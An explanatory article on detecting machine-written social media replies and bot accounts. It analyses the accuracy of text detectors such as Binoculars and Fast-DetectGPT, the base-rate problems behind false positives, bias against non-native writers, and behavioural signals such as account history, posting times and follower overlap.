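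The researchers next tried to make the models' replies more like human ones. They gave the models more of each user's own writing, trained them further on real replies, and had them write 20 candidates for each post so that a program could pick the one that looked most human. The classifier still identified 70% to 80% of replies correctly. Giving the models a description of the user, similar to the personas that operators write for their accounts, made almost no difference.

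The classifier's 75% accuracy is of limited use to a reader. If it misclassifies human and machine-written replies at the same rate, it is three times as likely to flag a machine-written reply as a human one. Where one reply in ten is machine-written, a flagged reply would then have only a 25% chance of being machine-written. The classifier was also trained on output from the models that wrote the test replies, an advantage nobody has with an unknown account.

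To find out what distinguished the replies from human ones, Pagan and colleagues trained another classifier on features a person can name, such as word count, hashtags and a toxicity score, which rates how abusive a text is. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three sites. They also counted words belonging to 194 topics and found differences in positive emotion, affection and optimism. Tuning removed many of these differences. On X, the number of topics that often differed fell from between 15 and 20 to seven, and only three of the nine models still showed any difference. Positive emotion still separated models from people on X and Bluesky, as negative emotion did on Reddit. Toxicity became a more important clue on X and Reddit.

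Their ranking of features doesn't show whether the models were too polite or too rude, but too polite is more likely. The simulated accounts that Ng and Carley built were far less abusive than real ones, and in Pagan and colleagues' tests, models with extra training to follow instructions were generally easier to detect than the versions without it. Developers use that training to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive, unlike many real political arguments.

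One polite reply is very weak evidence of a machine, because most human replies are polite too. If 10% of human replies and 2% of machine replies are rude, a machine's reply is only 1.09 times as likely to be polite as a person's (98% divided by 90%). Even 50 polite replies from one account may add little evidence, because some people are consistently polite. If a third of people are never rude, a machine is only about 1.1 times as likely as a person to write 50 replies without a rude one. That figure would be about 70 if people were rude at random. A rude reply is more informative, since people's replies are five times as likely to be rude, but an operator can ask a model for angry replies, as the requests behind fox8's hateful tweets showed.

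### Sounding human and saying what a human would say

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each machine reply was in meaning to the real user's reply. Their score is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts with the same meaning. For each post, they compared the models' original attempts with two selections from the 20 later candidates. The table gives the median scores.

| Site | Original attempt | Candidate that looked most human | Candidate closest to the real reply |
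|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

On all three sites, the replies that looked most human were further in meaning from the real person's reply than the original attempts. The candidates closest in meaning scored much higher on similarity but were not consistently harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human style and human meaning are competing goals, and that a model that sounds more human may fit the conversation less well.

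The results support a more modest conclusion, because the drop on X is only 0.02 and the score compares the machine's reply with just one person's answer. People answer the same post in many ways. Under the video of the flooded tent, a joke about the torch and an offer to lend a spare tent would both fit but score low against each other, so a low score doesn't mean that a reply missed the point.

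The overlap between the two selections also casts doubt on the idea that human-like style and closeness in meaning compete. If they did, the most human-looking of the 20 candidates would be the closest in meaning less than 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. It was the closest in 5% to 10% of cases, so style and meaning look unrelated rather than opposed. A reply that sounds natural may still not respond to the post, so checking its style doesn't replace checking its meaning.

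Low scores may also come from missing context. The models didn't have the full conversation that the real users could see, and software that sends a model only a post's text has a similar limit. The models all scored about the same, and the researchers suggest that missing context may matter more than the differences between them.

Eight of the nine models were small, with four to eight billion parameters. The exception, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, was no better at passing as human. Pagan and colleagues take this as evidence that size alone doesn't help, but a single larger model from 2024 is weak evidence for a general rule. The study is a good guide to how small models of that period wrote, but it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

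### Why lists of telltale words expire

Readers often share lists of words and punctuation marks that supposedly expose AI writing. Such a list can work for a while, but its value depends on how much more often models use a word than people do, and both rates can change. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Machine replies with the word | Human replies with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
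| A new model overuses a word | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| People pick it up, or have a model polish their replies | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| A later model uses it as often as people do | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Developers train the habit away | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |

By the last stage, the word is four times as common in human replies as in machine ones. Anyone still using the list will mostly accuse real people, particularly those who picked up the word by reading a lot of AI writing. Publishing a list can speed up this change, because developers and operators read it too.

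Pagan and colleagues saw a similar change within one experiment. On X, the number of hashtags and emojis was among the best clues to the models' original attempts. After tuning, those clues weakened, and average word length became the strongest clue on all three sites. Readers relying on a list of signs from the original attempts would then have looked for the wrong features, though a newly trained classifier could still tell the models' text from people's.

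Parfenov's older detector is another example. He built it to catch the clichés, em dashes and constant positivity of older "Great post!" comments. It gave the comments under his distillation article an average score of 0.25 and classed them as human. He had designed the detector as a caricature and expected it to fail, so the result is only an illustration of the problem.

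## Detectors that read the text

Parfenov wrote his detector's rules by hand, so it could find only the writing habits he had thought of. Most detectors don't use handwritten rules. A *training-free detector* uses a language model's word probabilities to measure how predictable a text is. A *trained detector* is a classifier that learns from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. Both kinds normally receive the text alone, without the post or conversation it belongs to.

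### Training-free detectors

A language model builds its text from words to which it gives a high probability, so machine-written text is usually easier for another language model to predict than human text is. A training-free detector runs a text through an openly available model and records the probability that the model gave each word before it appeared. An improbable word has a high *surprise*:

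surprise in bits = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 12.5% has a surprise of 3 bits. Researchers call a text's average surprise per word its *log-perplexity*, and the simplest detectors flag texts with low log-perplexity.

This average depends on the subject as well as the writer. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara, a large rodent, that is an astrophysicist. Few texts combine those subjects, so the paragraph's average surprise was well above that of typical human writing. The request made the words likely for GPT-4, but the detector had only the answer. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem.

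Their detector, Binoculars, uses two models to estimate how much surprise to expect from a text:

Binoculars score = average surprise of the actual words to model A ÷ average surprise to model B of the words that model A predicts

Suppose a text so far reads "We finally moved into our new", and the two models predict the next word as follows.

| Next word | Probability, model A | Surprise to A | Probability, model B | Surprise to B |
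|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 50% | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| flat | 25% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| office | 12.5% | 3 | 12.5% | 3 |
| boat | 12.5% | 3 | 12.5% | 3 |

The expected surprise is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 2 bits. If the next word is "house", the ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and if it is "boat", the ratio is 1.5. The detector averages the actual and expected surprise over the whole text before dividing. At positions like this one, a program that drew every word from model A's predictions would average 1.75 bits of surprise, for a score of 0.875.

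The published version of Binoculars uses two versions of Falcon, an open model with seven billion parameters, as A and B. Human texts score about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags any text that scores below about 0.90. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73. On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, make a similar comparison by subtraction:

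Fast-DetectGPT score = (log-probability of the actual words − expected log-probability) ÷ standard deviation

Fast-DetectGPT finds the expected value and the standard deviation by drawing 10,000 alternative words at each position and looking up the probability the model assigns to each word. Machine-written passages typically score around 3 and human ones around 0. An earlier detector, DetectGPT, had to rewrite each text about a hundred times and score every rewrite separately, so a job that took it 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC was 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's.

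### Trained detectors

Developers train a detector on a large collection of texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. They usually start from an existing language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, because it already represents the meanings of words. For each text, the program computes a score between 0 (human) and 1 (machine), compares it with the label and adjusts its internal weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the developers test the program on texts it has not seen.

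A detector trained on examples of human and machine text may learn the wrong differences between them. If all the human examples are about football and all the machine examples are about finance, it can separate them by subject and learn nothing about who wrote them. To avoid this, Emi and Spero (2024) of Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, have a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text, similar in subject and length. They then run the detector on many more human texts and retrain it on the ones it wrongly flags, along with their mirrors. They report that this reduces false positives by orders of magnitude for kinds of text with plentiful human examples, such as reviews.

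A trained detector works reliably only on the kinds of machine text it was trained on. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) identified AI-written tweets with up to 99% accuracy under ideal conditions, but accuracy fell sharply for models that had been adapted to social media and that a defender could not examine. Training-free detectors need no examples, but their accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) cite a test in which one such detector, Binoculars, reached an AUC of only 0.55 on text by Claude, hardly better than guessing, compared with at least 0.88 for several other models.

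### Why short replies are hard

The Fast-DetectGPT formula shows why short machine-written texts are harder to detect. It divides the gap between a text's actual and expected log-probability by the standard deviation. For a machine-written text, the gap grows in proportion to the number of words, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the score rises with the square root of the text's length.

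Suppose human texts score 0 on average, 135-word machine texts score 3, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. Machine-written replies of 15 words with the same average gap per word score only 1 on average, with the same standard deviation. The AUC is 0.98 for the long texts and 0.76 for the replies. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the detector catches 91% of the long machine texts but only 26% of the machine replies.

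A short reply also contains little context for the detector to use. In the paragraph about the capybara, the first mention of the animal is surprising, but it makes later mentions easier to predict. The joke under the video of the flooded tent, "At least the torch is having a nice swim", ends before this can happen. Without the video, the joke looks surprising to the detector whether a person or a model wrote it.

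Stock phrases cause the opposite mistake, where a detector classes human writing as machine-written. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars did this with three of 11 famous texts, including the US Constitution, because language models have practically memorised them. "Congratulations, well deserved!" is far more common than any clause of the Constitution. People and models both write it, so even a perfect detector could classify it only by how often each group uses it.

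*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied two training-free detectors to 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect comments by only one of the models tested, GPT-4o, and Binoculars by only two, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Fast-DetectGPT indicated that machine-written comments had declined in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities, but Binoculars did not.

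### A test on 263,594 pairs of messages

Trokhymovych and colleagues ran the most direct test of detectors on short social media messages, using models that imitated individual Reddit and Telegram users. They collected 73,521 real messages by 6,326 people in 36 forums and channels and 17 languages. One model wrote a description of each person from up to ten earlier conversations. Two others, Google's Gemma 3n (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (235 billion), then wrote a message that the person might have posted at the same point in the thread as the real one.

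This produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages. The models were instructed to write about the same number of words as the real message, and the researchers removed some typographical differences so that detectors couldn't rely on them. They trained several detectors on most of the data and tested them on messages by 1,772 people whose writing was not in the training data.

They also tested the detectors on tweets connected with fox8, the botnet that posted its own refusals in 2022 and 2023. This was an *out-of-distribution test*, meaning that the detectors had not trained on data from that source. The table gives the AUC for single messages.

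| Detector | Reddit and Telegram | fox8 data |
|---|---|---|
| GECScore (training-free) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Binoculars (training-free) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (training-free) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| OSM-Det (trained on other data) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Classifier using listed language features | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| mBERT classifier | 0.96 | 0.72 |
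| Gemma 3 classifier | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.97 | 0.71 |

GECScore has a language model correct a text's grammar and measures how little the text changes. The last four detectors were trained on the researchers' own data. OSM-Det and the MultiSocial classifier were trained on other datasets, on which they scored 0.999 and 0.97.

Every detector that scored above 0.9 on familiar data did much worse on fox8. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on reworded human posts, as in MultiSocial, learn too little about real bots. Their own detectors beat the others by about 0.1 on fox8, but still scored about 0.25 lower there than on familiar data. In the first column, the same two models wrote both the training and test messages under the same instructions, so a detector could learn patterns specific to those models, but an operator will probably use a different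 one.

The fox8 column may also understate the detectors' ability. The dataset's creators identified bot accounts that had exposed themselves, and every tweet from those accounts is labeled as a bot's. If the operator's software sometimes posted fixed text or copied someone else's, no detector could find signs of a language model in those tweets.

Three conditions affected the results on the Reddit and Telegram data.

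| Condition | RoBERTa classifier | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Generator had the person's similar conversations | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Generator did not have them | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Gemma wrote the message (8 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Qwen wrote the message (235 billion parameters) | 0.96 | 0.61 |

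Small drops in the trained detector's AUC can mean large increases in the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. An AUC of 0.99 means that a human message outscores a machine one in about 1% of random pairs. For messages under 50 characters, this happens in 8% of pairs. Giving the generator the person's earlier conversations more than triples the share, from 1.4% to 4.7%.

A 15-word reply usually has 50 to 150 characters. At that length, the trained detector does well on the models it was trained on, while Binoculars ranks the wrong message higher in a third of pairs. The RoBERTa classifier scored at least 0.93 in 16 of the 17 languages but only 0.73 in Chinese.

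The researchers note that some of the "human" Telegram messages may have come from bots, although the Reddit messages date from before October 2018, so no recent language model wrote them. They also note that the study covers only popular channels on two platforms, and that the fox8 accounts were easy to detect because the dataset consists of bots that revealed themselves before AI writing was as good as it is now. Since the larger model was harder to detect, the researchers expect that developers will have to keep retraining detectors on the output of newer models.

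### Judging an account by many replies

It is often more useful to detect bot accounts than single fake replies, and an account usually provides many replies to judge. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's messages. On the fox8 data, the mBERT classifier's AUC rose from 0.72 for single messages to 0.99 for accounts. The AUC of Binoculars rose only from 0.55 to 0.69.

Averaging works because luck cancels out. One human reply may happen to sound like a machine, but 20 replies by the same person seldom all do. If scores follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread for humans and machines, and an account's replies are independent, then

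AUC for n replies = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one reply))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a single-reply AUC of 0.72, Φ⁻¹ is 0.58. With 20 replies, √20 × 0.58 is about 2.6, and Φ(2.6) is about 0.995. Five replies would give 0.90 and ten would give 0.97.

Trokhymovych and colleagues measured about 0.97 with 20 messages per account, so 20 real messages were worth about ten independent ones. The gap suggests that one account's messages resemble each other. They share a persona, a set of instructions and often a subject, so when a detector misjudges one it is likely to misjudge others. A correlation of just 0.05 between their scores would be enough to halve their value, since the number of independent replies to which n replies are equivalent is

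n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Scores that don't follow a normal curve could also explain part of the difference.

Longer conversations also made detection more accurate in customer-service chats. *SPADE* (2025) tested three methods for detecting, while a chat is still going on, whether the customer is a chatbot. After the customer's first message, two of them had F1 scores below 0.8 and the third scored 0.91. The third method's score rose to 0.98 as more messages arrived.

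### How often a flag is wrong

In the earlier example, where 10% of replies are machine-written, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human replies is wrong in 36% of its flags. On a site with a million replies a day, it would wrongly flag 45,000 human replies daily.

Under the same assumption of normal curves, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.96 to achieve even those rates. The best classifiers reached that AUC on familiar data. The table shows the results for other AUCs if 10% of the items are machine-made and the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

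| What the detector scores | AUC | Machine items caught | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message like its training data | 0.96 | 80% | 36% |
| One message, training-free detector | 0.68 | 16% | 73% |
| One message from the fox8 data | 0.72 | 21% | 69% |
| Twenty messages by one fox8 account | 0.97 | 84% | 35% |

Most flags on single unfamiliar messages are wrong. Judging an account by 20 messages allows a stricter cutoff. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch 63% of the bot accounts, and one flag in eight would be wrong. At the same rate, it would catch 7% when judging single messages, and more than half of its flags would be wrong.

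Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically and say that a person should review any penalty. Geng and Poibeau likewise recommend treating scores only as a reference.

### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

Averaging many replies makes a detector more likely to wrongly flag people whose ordinary style resembles a machine's. For example, on the detector with a single-reply AUC of 0.72, a person's replies might score, on average, half a standard deviation above a typical person's. A cutoff that flags 5% of typical people on one reply would flag this person 13% of the time. An equally strict cutoff for averages of 20 replies would flag them 72% of the time.

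The first writers known to face this problem were people writing in a second language. The 2025 thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes a 2023 experiment in which seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The likely cause was the simple vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which made them easier to predict. When ChatGPT enriched their wording, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

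A detector that allows for expected surprise should be fairer to people who write simply, because simple writing lowers the expected surprise too. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website for learners of English and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. It classified 99.67% of each set correctly.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They obtained 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing company, each in two versions, before and after revision by a native English speaker. To measure false positives they used manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written because they came before the widespread use of ChatGPT. These are the rates for some of the 13 detectors they tested:

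| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR (trained) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa (trained, 2019) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-likelihood (simple predictability) | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Human editing raised some detectors' AI scores and lowered others', although the writer and the content stayed the same. The more an editor changed, the further the scores moved. This is good evidence that the detectors respond to style, but the changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13. The high rates in the table are weaker evidence of bias against non-native writers, because Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers and used each detector's standard settings. A rate as high as 93% could result from a badly chosen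 cutoff that would also flag most native speakers' writing.

Academic manuscripts are also much longer than replies. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its tool wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Almost every reply is shorter than that. According to the same paper, existing reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI are anecdotal.

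The number of false positives also depends on whether AI-assisted replies count as machine-written. Geng and Poibeau found that papers use terms like "machine-written" for anything from text a model wrote on request to text it translated or reworded.

### Commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors do better than the open ones on long texts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of passages that recent models had written from a simple request, but missed 10% to 18% of those written in imitation of a particular author.

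No errors in 495 passages is an excellent result, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a site that scanned a million human texts would wrongly flag about 6,000. A 500-word passage is also about 33 times as long as a 15-word reply.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) includes a comparison of detectors on passages of fewer than 50 words. The passages were about 160 short reviews, blog posts and news items written by people before 2020, and counterparts written by four models from 2025. Originality.ai would not score some of them, so the comparison covers only two other commercial detectors and an open one based on RoBERTa.

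| | Pangram | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% to 2.5% | 0% to 3.3% | 29% to 49% |
| Machine-written reviews and blog posts missed | 0% to 7% | 0% to 20% | 9% to 42% |
| Machine-written news items missed | 0% to 22% | 0% to 44% | 0% to 44% |

Each range covers different kinds of text, and the range for missed passages also covers different models. The news results are all multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from only nine passages per model. Pangram's results are still impressive for such short texts, but the share of its flags that are wrong also depends on how much of the text is machine-written. On restaurant reviews, where it did worst on human writing, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human reviews and caught about 97% of the machine-written ones. If one review in ten were machine-written, nearly one flag in five would be wrong.

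In their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas adjust each detector's cutoff to suit the passages being tested, including the short ones. A moderator who doesn't know which passages are AI-written can't do this, so the detectors may perform worse in use. A passage of just under 50 words is also three times as long as a typical short reply, so Pangram's accuracy may not hold for replies like "So true, well said".

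Price is another limit. In the study, Pangram charged an average of $0.0016 to check a short passage, and GPTZero charged $0.0040. The cheapest model in the cost example above can write a reply for $0.00005, so checking a reply with Pangram costs 32 times as much as generating it. A platform could spend less by running its own detector or by checking only suspicious accounts.

### Whether any detector checks that a reply fits its post

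The detectors described so far measure whether a text resembles what models write. They don't compare a reply with the post above it, so they miss mistakes in how the reply responds to that post, which are the mistakes readers notice most easily. This is true even when a general-purpose language model is the judge. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on posts about disasters, gives its judging model the post with the instruction "Consider only the text itself."

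Some recent detectors allow for missing context, but only in a general way. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) places a generic request in front of a text and measures how much more probable the text becomes. The increase tends to be larger for machine-written text, which usually began as an answer to a request. A different paper also called *SPADE* (2026) uses a soft prompt, a string of numbers learned in training that replaces written instructions.

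Detectors need such substitutes for essays because the original request is private. For a reply on social media, an important part of the request is public, because anyone can see the post being answered. A training-free detector given the post could measure how predictable the reply is as an answer to it, which would reduce the capybara problem. With the video of the flooded tent, "torch" and "swim" would be less surprising.

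No published detector appears to work this way or score whether a reply fits its post. The closest is probably the one in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025), which looks for language models in chat conversations. It considers what each message does in the conversation and combines evidence from several messages. However, the paper describes using the full conversation as difficult because only one of the two parties is under suspicion.

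*Interaction Theater* (2026) measured how well comments fit their posts, without trying to detect machines. It analysed about 50,000 comments from a site where AI agents, programs that act on their own, talk to each other. The median comment shared no meaningful words with its post. Longer comments were more specific to their posts.

Shared words are a poor measure of whether a reply understands the post, though. The joke about the torch fits the tent caption but shares no meaningful word with it, while "Nothing beats quality gear. Which tent is it?" repeats "tent" and misses the point. *Superminds Test* (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a language model, to rate how much each reply contributed to the discussion of its post, from 0 to 5. "Great post!" scores 1, and a reply that develops or challenges the argument with evidence scores 5. A low rating shows that a reply is empty, but many human replies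 are empty too.

A detector could combine evidence from style and fit. In the example with a 10% base rate, a flag from a style detector raises the odds that a reply is machine-written from 1:9 to 16:9. If the reply also misses the point, and bots do that six times as often as people, the odds rise to 96:9, a 91% probability. This assumes that style and fit are independent, which is plausible because Pagan and colleagues found little connection between sounding human and saying what a human would say.

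Platforms are best placed to build such a detector, because they already store every quoted post, thread and video. But a platform would have to find out how often its own users misunderstand what they are replying to before deciding how much weight to give such a mistake.

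## Evidence from behaviour and links between accounts

A better language model improves the wording of a reply, but it doesn't change when the account joined, how soon after a post the reply appeared, or how many other accounts made the same point around the same time. Platforms have all of this information, and outsiders can see much of it. These signs can suggest that an account is fake but don't prove it, because real people also open new accounts, reply quickly and agree with one another.

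### Account age and history

A public profile normally shows a joining date and the numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. Dividing each number by the account's age in days gives daily rates. Dividing the number of accounts followed by the number of followers gives a ratio that is high when an account seeks attention and gets little. An account that follows 2,000 others and has 40 followers has a ratio of 50. But someone who joined last week, followed 60 people and has two followers also has a high ratio, 30.

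In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how well account history and profile data can identify bots without the text. The dataset contained 2,432 English-language Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, of which reviewers had labelled 1,045 as bots after looking at their profiles. One classifier received 24 features of each account's history and profile, such as daily rates, follower ratios, blank profile fields and the number of digits in the username. Another received 12 simple features of the biography and one post, such as length and the number of links and hashtags. The error rates below come from 730 accounts that Katyal kept out of training.

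| What the classifier received | AUC | Humans wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.830 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Account history | 0.977 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Both | 0.981 | 2.2% | 10.2% |

Katyal then removed surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the bots' tweets to imitate an operator who has a language model tidy up every post. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's necessarily stayed at 0.981 because the edits did not change its data. Katyal concludes that platforms should rely mainly on account history and use text for confirmation.

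The comparison is biased towards account history. The text classifier counted hashtags and exclamation marks, so it was much cruder than the detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained. The reviewers labelled the accounts after looking at the same profiles that supplied most of the best-performing features. Twitter then gave verified badges mainly to public figures, and 46% of the human accounts had one, compared with 1% of the bots. A typical human account had roughly 10,000 followers and a typical bot fewer than 200. The account-history classifier therefore learned partly to tell well-known people from bots, and it would probably flag ordinary users with 150 followers more than 3.4% of the time. Even at 3.4%, if one account in ten is a bot, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

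No language model ran any of these bots, and when one does run a bot, the account's age can wrongly suggest a human. Katyal's human accounts were on average 6.6 years old and the bots 3.9, but most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. Katyal accepts that these features fail on an account with a long history under another owner, and suggests looking for a break in that history, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political posts. A genuine user's account may show the same break, for example when their town is about to lose its hospital.

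### Posting times and reply delay

Reply delay is the time between a post and the reply to it. At 40 words a minute, a 40-word reply takes a minute to type, so one that appears ten seconds after the post came from software or from someone who pasted a ready-made text. A three-word reply after ten seconds is unremarkable, because many people get notifications from their favourite accounts. The median delay over many replies, compared with their length, is therefore a better measure than the delay of the fastest reply. A slow reply is not evidence that a person wrote it, as the fake-support accounts in TBTrackerX that wait before replying suggest.

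Another method is to count an account's posts in each hour of the day. Most people stop posting to sleep, so an account that posts evenly through all 24 hours is run either by software or by several people. Legitimate accounts can show the same pattern, such as those of a charity with staff in three countries or a small business that schedules its posts.

Timing becomes more informative when two accounts share it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of coordinated channels on Telegram, looked for pairs that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict. The simplest prediction is

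expected coincidences = intervals in which A posts × intervals in which B posts ÷ all intervals

Two weeks contain 10,080 two-minute intervals. If two accounts each post in 140 of them, they should post in the same interval about twice by chance, so 40 coincidences would need another explanation. One innocent explanation is a shared daily routine. If both people post only during the same eight hours, there are only a third as many intervals, and chance produces about six coincidences. Another is a shared event, since a goal or a gaffe in a televised debate prompts thousands of strangers to post within the same two minutes.

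### Spread of topics

A program can sort an account's posts by subject and measure how widely they spread. A common measure is *entropy*:

entropy in bits = −Σ (share of posts on a subject × log₂ of that share)

An account that divides its posts evenly among eight subjects has a topic entropy of 3 bits. One that writes about cryptocurrency 90% of the time and football the rest has 0.47 bits, and one that never changes the subject has 0. Software that searches for a keyword will tend to produce a low figure, while software that replies to whatever is popular will produce a high one. People's accounts can also have low or high entropy, such as those of a birdwatcher who posts only about birds and a retired teacher who comments on every subject.

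Comparing an account with its own past is more useful than comparing it with an average. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model run 100 simulated Telegram channels, each based on the history of a real one. Half of the simulated posts concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, compared with a quarter of the real posts from the same period. The model had focused too heavily on the most prominent subject. Other models may do the same, but the experiment used only one, and people also become preoccupied with a war.

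### Regular sequences and TRACE-Bot

Some accounts run by software repeat the same actions in the same order. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition with file compression. It replaced each of an account's tweets with a letter (O for an original tweet, R for a retweet, P for a reply), put the letters in chronological order and compressed them with zlib, a standard software library. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size.

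Compression describes repetition briefly. A hundred replies in a row, each recorded as the letter P, take up 100 bytes. zlib can shrink them to about 12 bytes, a ratio of 0.12, by storing, in effect, "P, 100 times". If the account mixes replies, retweets and original posts irregularly and in equal numbers, no method can be expected to get below about 20 bytes, a ratio of 0.20, and zlib will need more. (Wang and colleagues write that repetitive sequences get higher ratios, but under their own definition the ratios are lower.) A customer-service worker who only replies, a fan who only retweets and a newspaper that only posts its own headlines all produce perfectly regular sequences. The letters also don't record what the tweets say or how far apart in time they are.

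TRACE-Bot combines these figures with each account's profile, whose text it runs through the language model GPT-2, and with scores from two text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, summarised over the account's tweets. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the program on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and an equal number of human accounts, and BotSim-24 contains 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots from a simulation. They also ran the program with some of the data removed to see what each kind contributed. The table gives the share of accounts it classified correctly.

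| What the program received | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Sequence data only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The main results are excellent, but profile data alone matched the full program on one dataset and beat it on the other. Sequences did fairly well on fox8 and poorly on the simulated bots, where a rival program that labelled almost every account a bot scored 50%. Pasricha and Hayes's 2019 method, which also relies on compression, similarly scored 82% on fox8 and 53% on the simulated bots.

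Even the 88% may partly reflect how researchers collected the datasets. TRACE-Bot uses the compressed length as well as the ratio, and longer sequences take up more space. Fox8-23 has an average of 191 tweets per human and 131 per bot, and BotSim-24 has 130 and 68. A program could therefore do better than chance by labelling accounts with fewer tweets as bots.

The profile results raise a similar doubt. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from older collections, mostly from 2017 to 2019, while the bots were tweeting in late 2022 and early 2023. Profile data include the creation date, running totals and the settings available at the time, so the program may partly have learned to tell profiles apart by download date. Its training and test accounts came from the same dataset each time, so its scores can't rule this out.

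### Shared followers

The follower overlap of two accounts is the number of followers they share divided by the number of different people who follow either. If each has 80 followers and 20 follow both, the overlap is 20 ÷ 140, or 14%. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, two strangers normally share no followers unless they have a common interest. Overlap throughout a group of accounts therefore suggests a common owner. The fox8 accounts overlapped because they followed one another.

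Members of a choir also follow one another, as do colleagues, siblings and writers who have agreed to follow back anyone who follows them. Such groups usually differ from a botnet in other ways. Choir members, for example, joined the platform in different years and have friends with no connection to the choir.

Programs can learn these patterns from large maps of links between accounts, but with mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, eight such programs correctly classified between 52% and 98% of the accounts in the Fox8-23 dataset. The best, CACL, was less than one percentage point behind TRACE-Bot on both datasets.

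### The same meaning from many accounts

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns on several continents that posed as grassroots movements and found very similar patterns in all of them. It attributes this to hired workers, who don't believe in the cause and so put little effort into giving each account its own personality. That explanation is weaker for campaigns that use a language model, which can vary the wording as often as the operator asks. But a campaign's accounts still need to push the same message, however different their profiles are.

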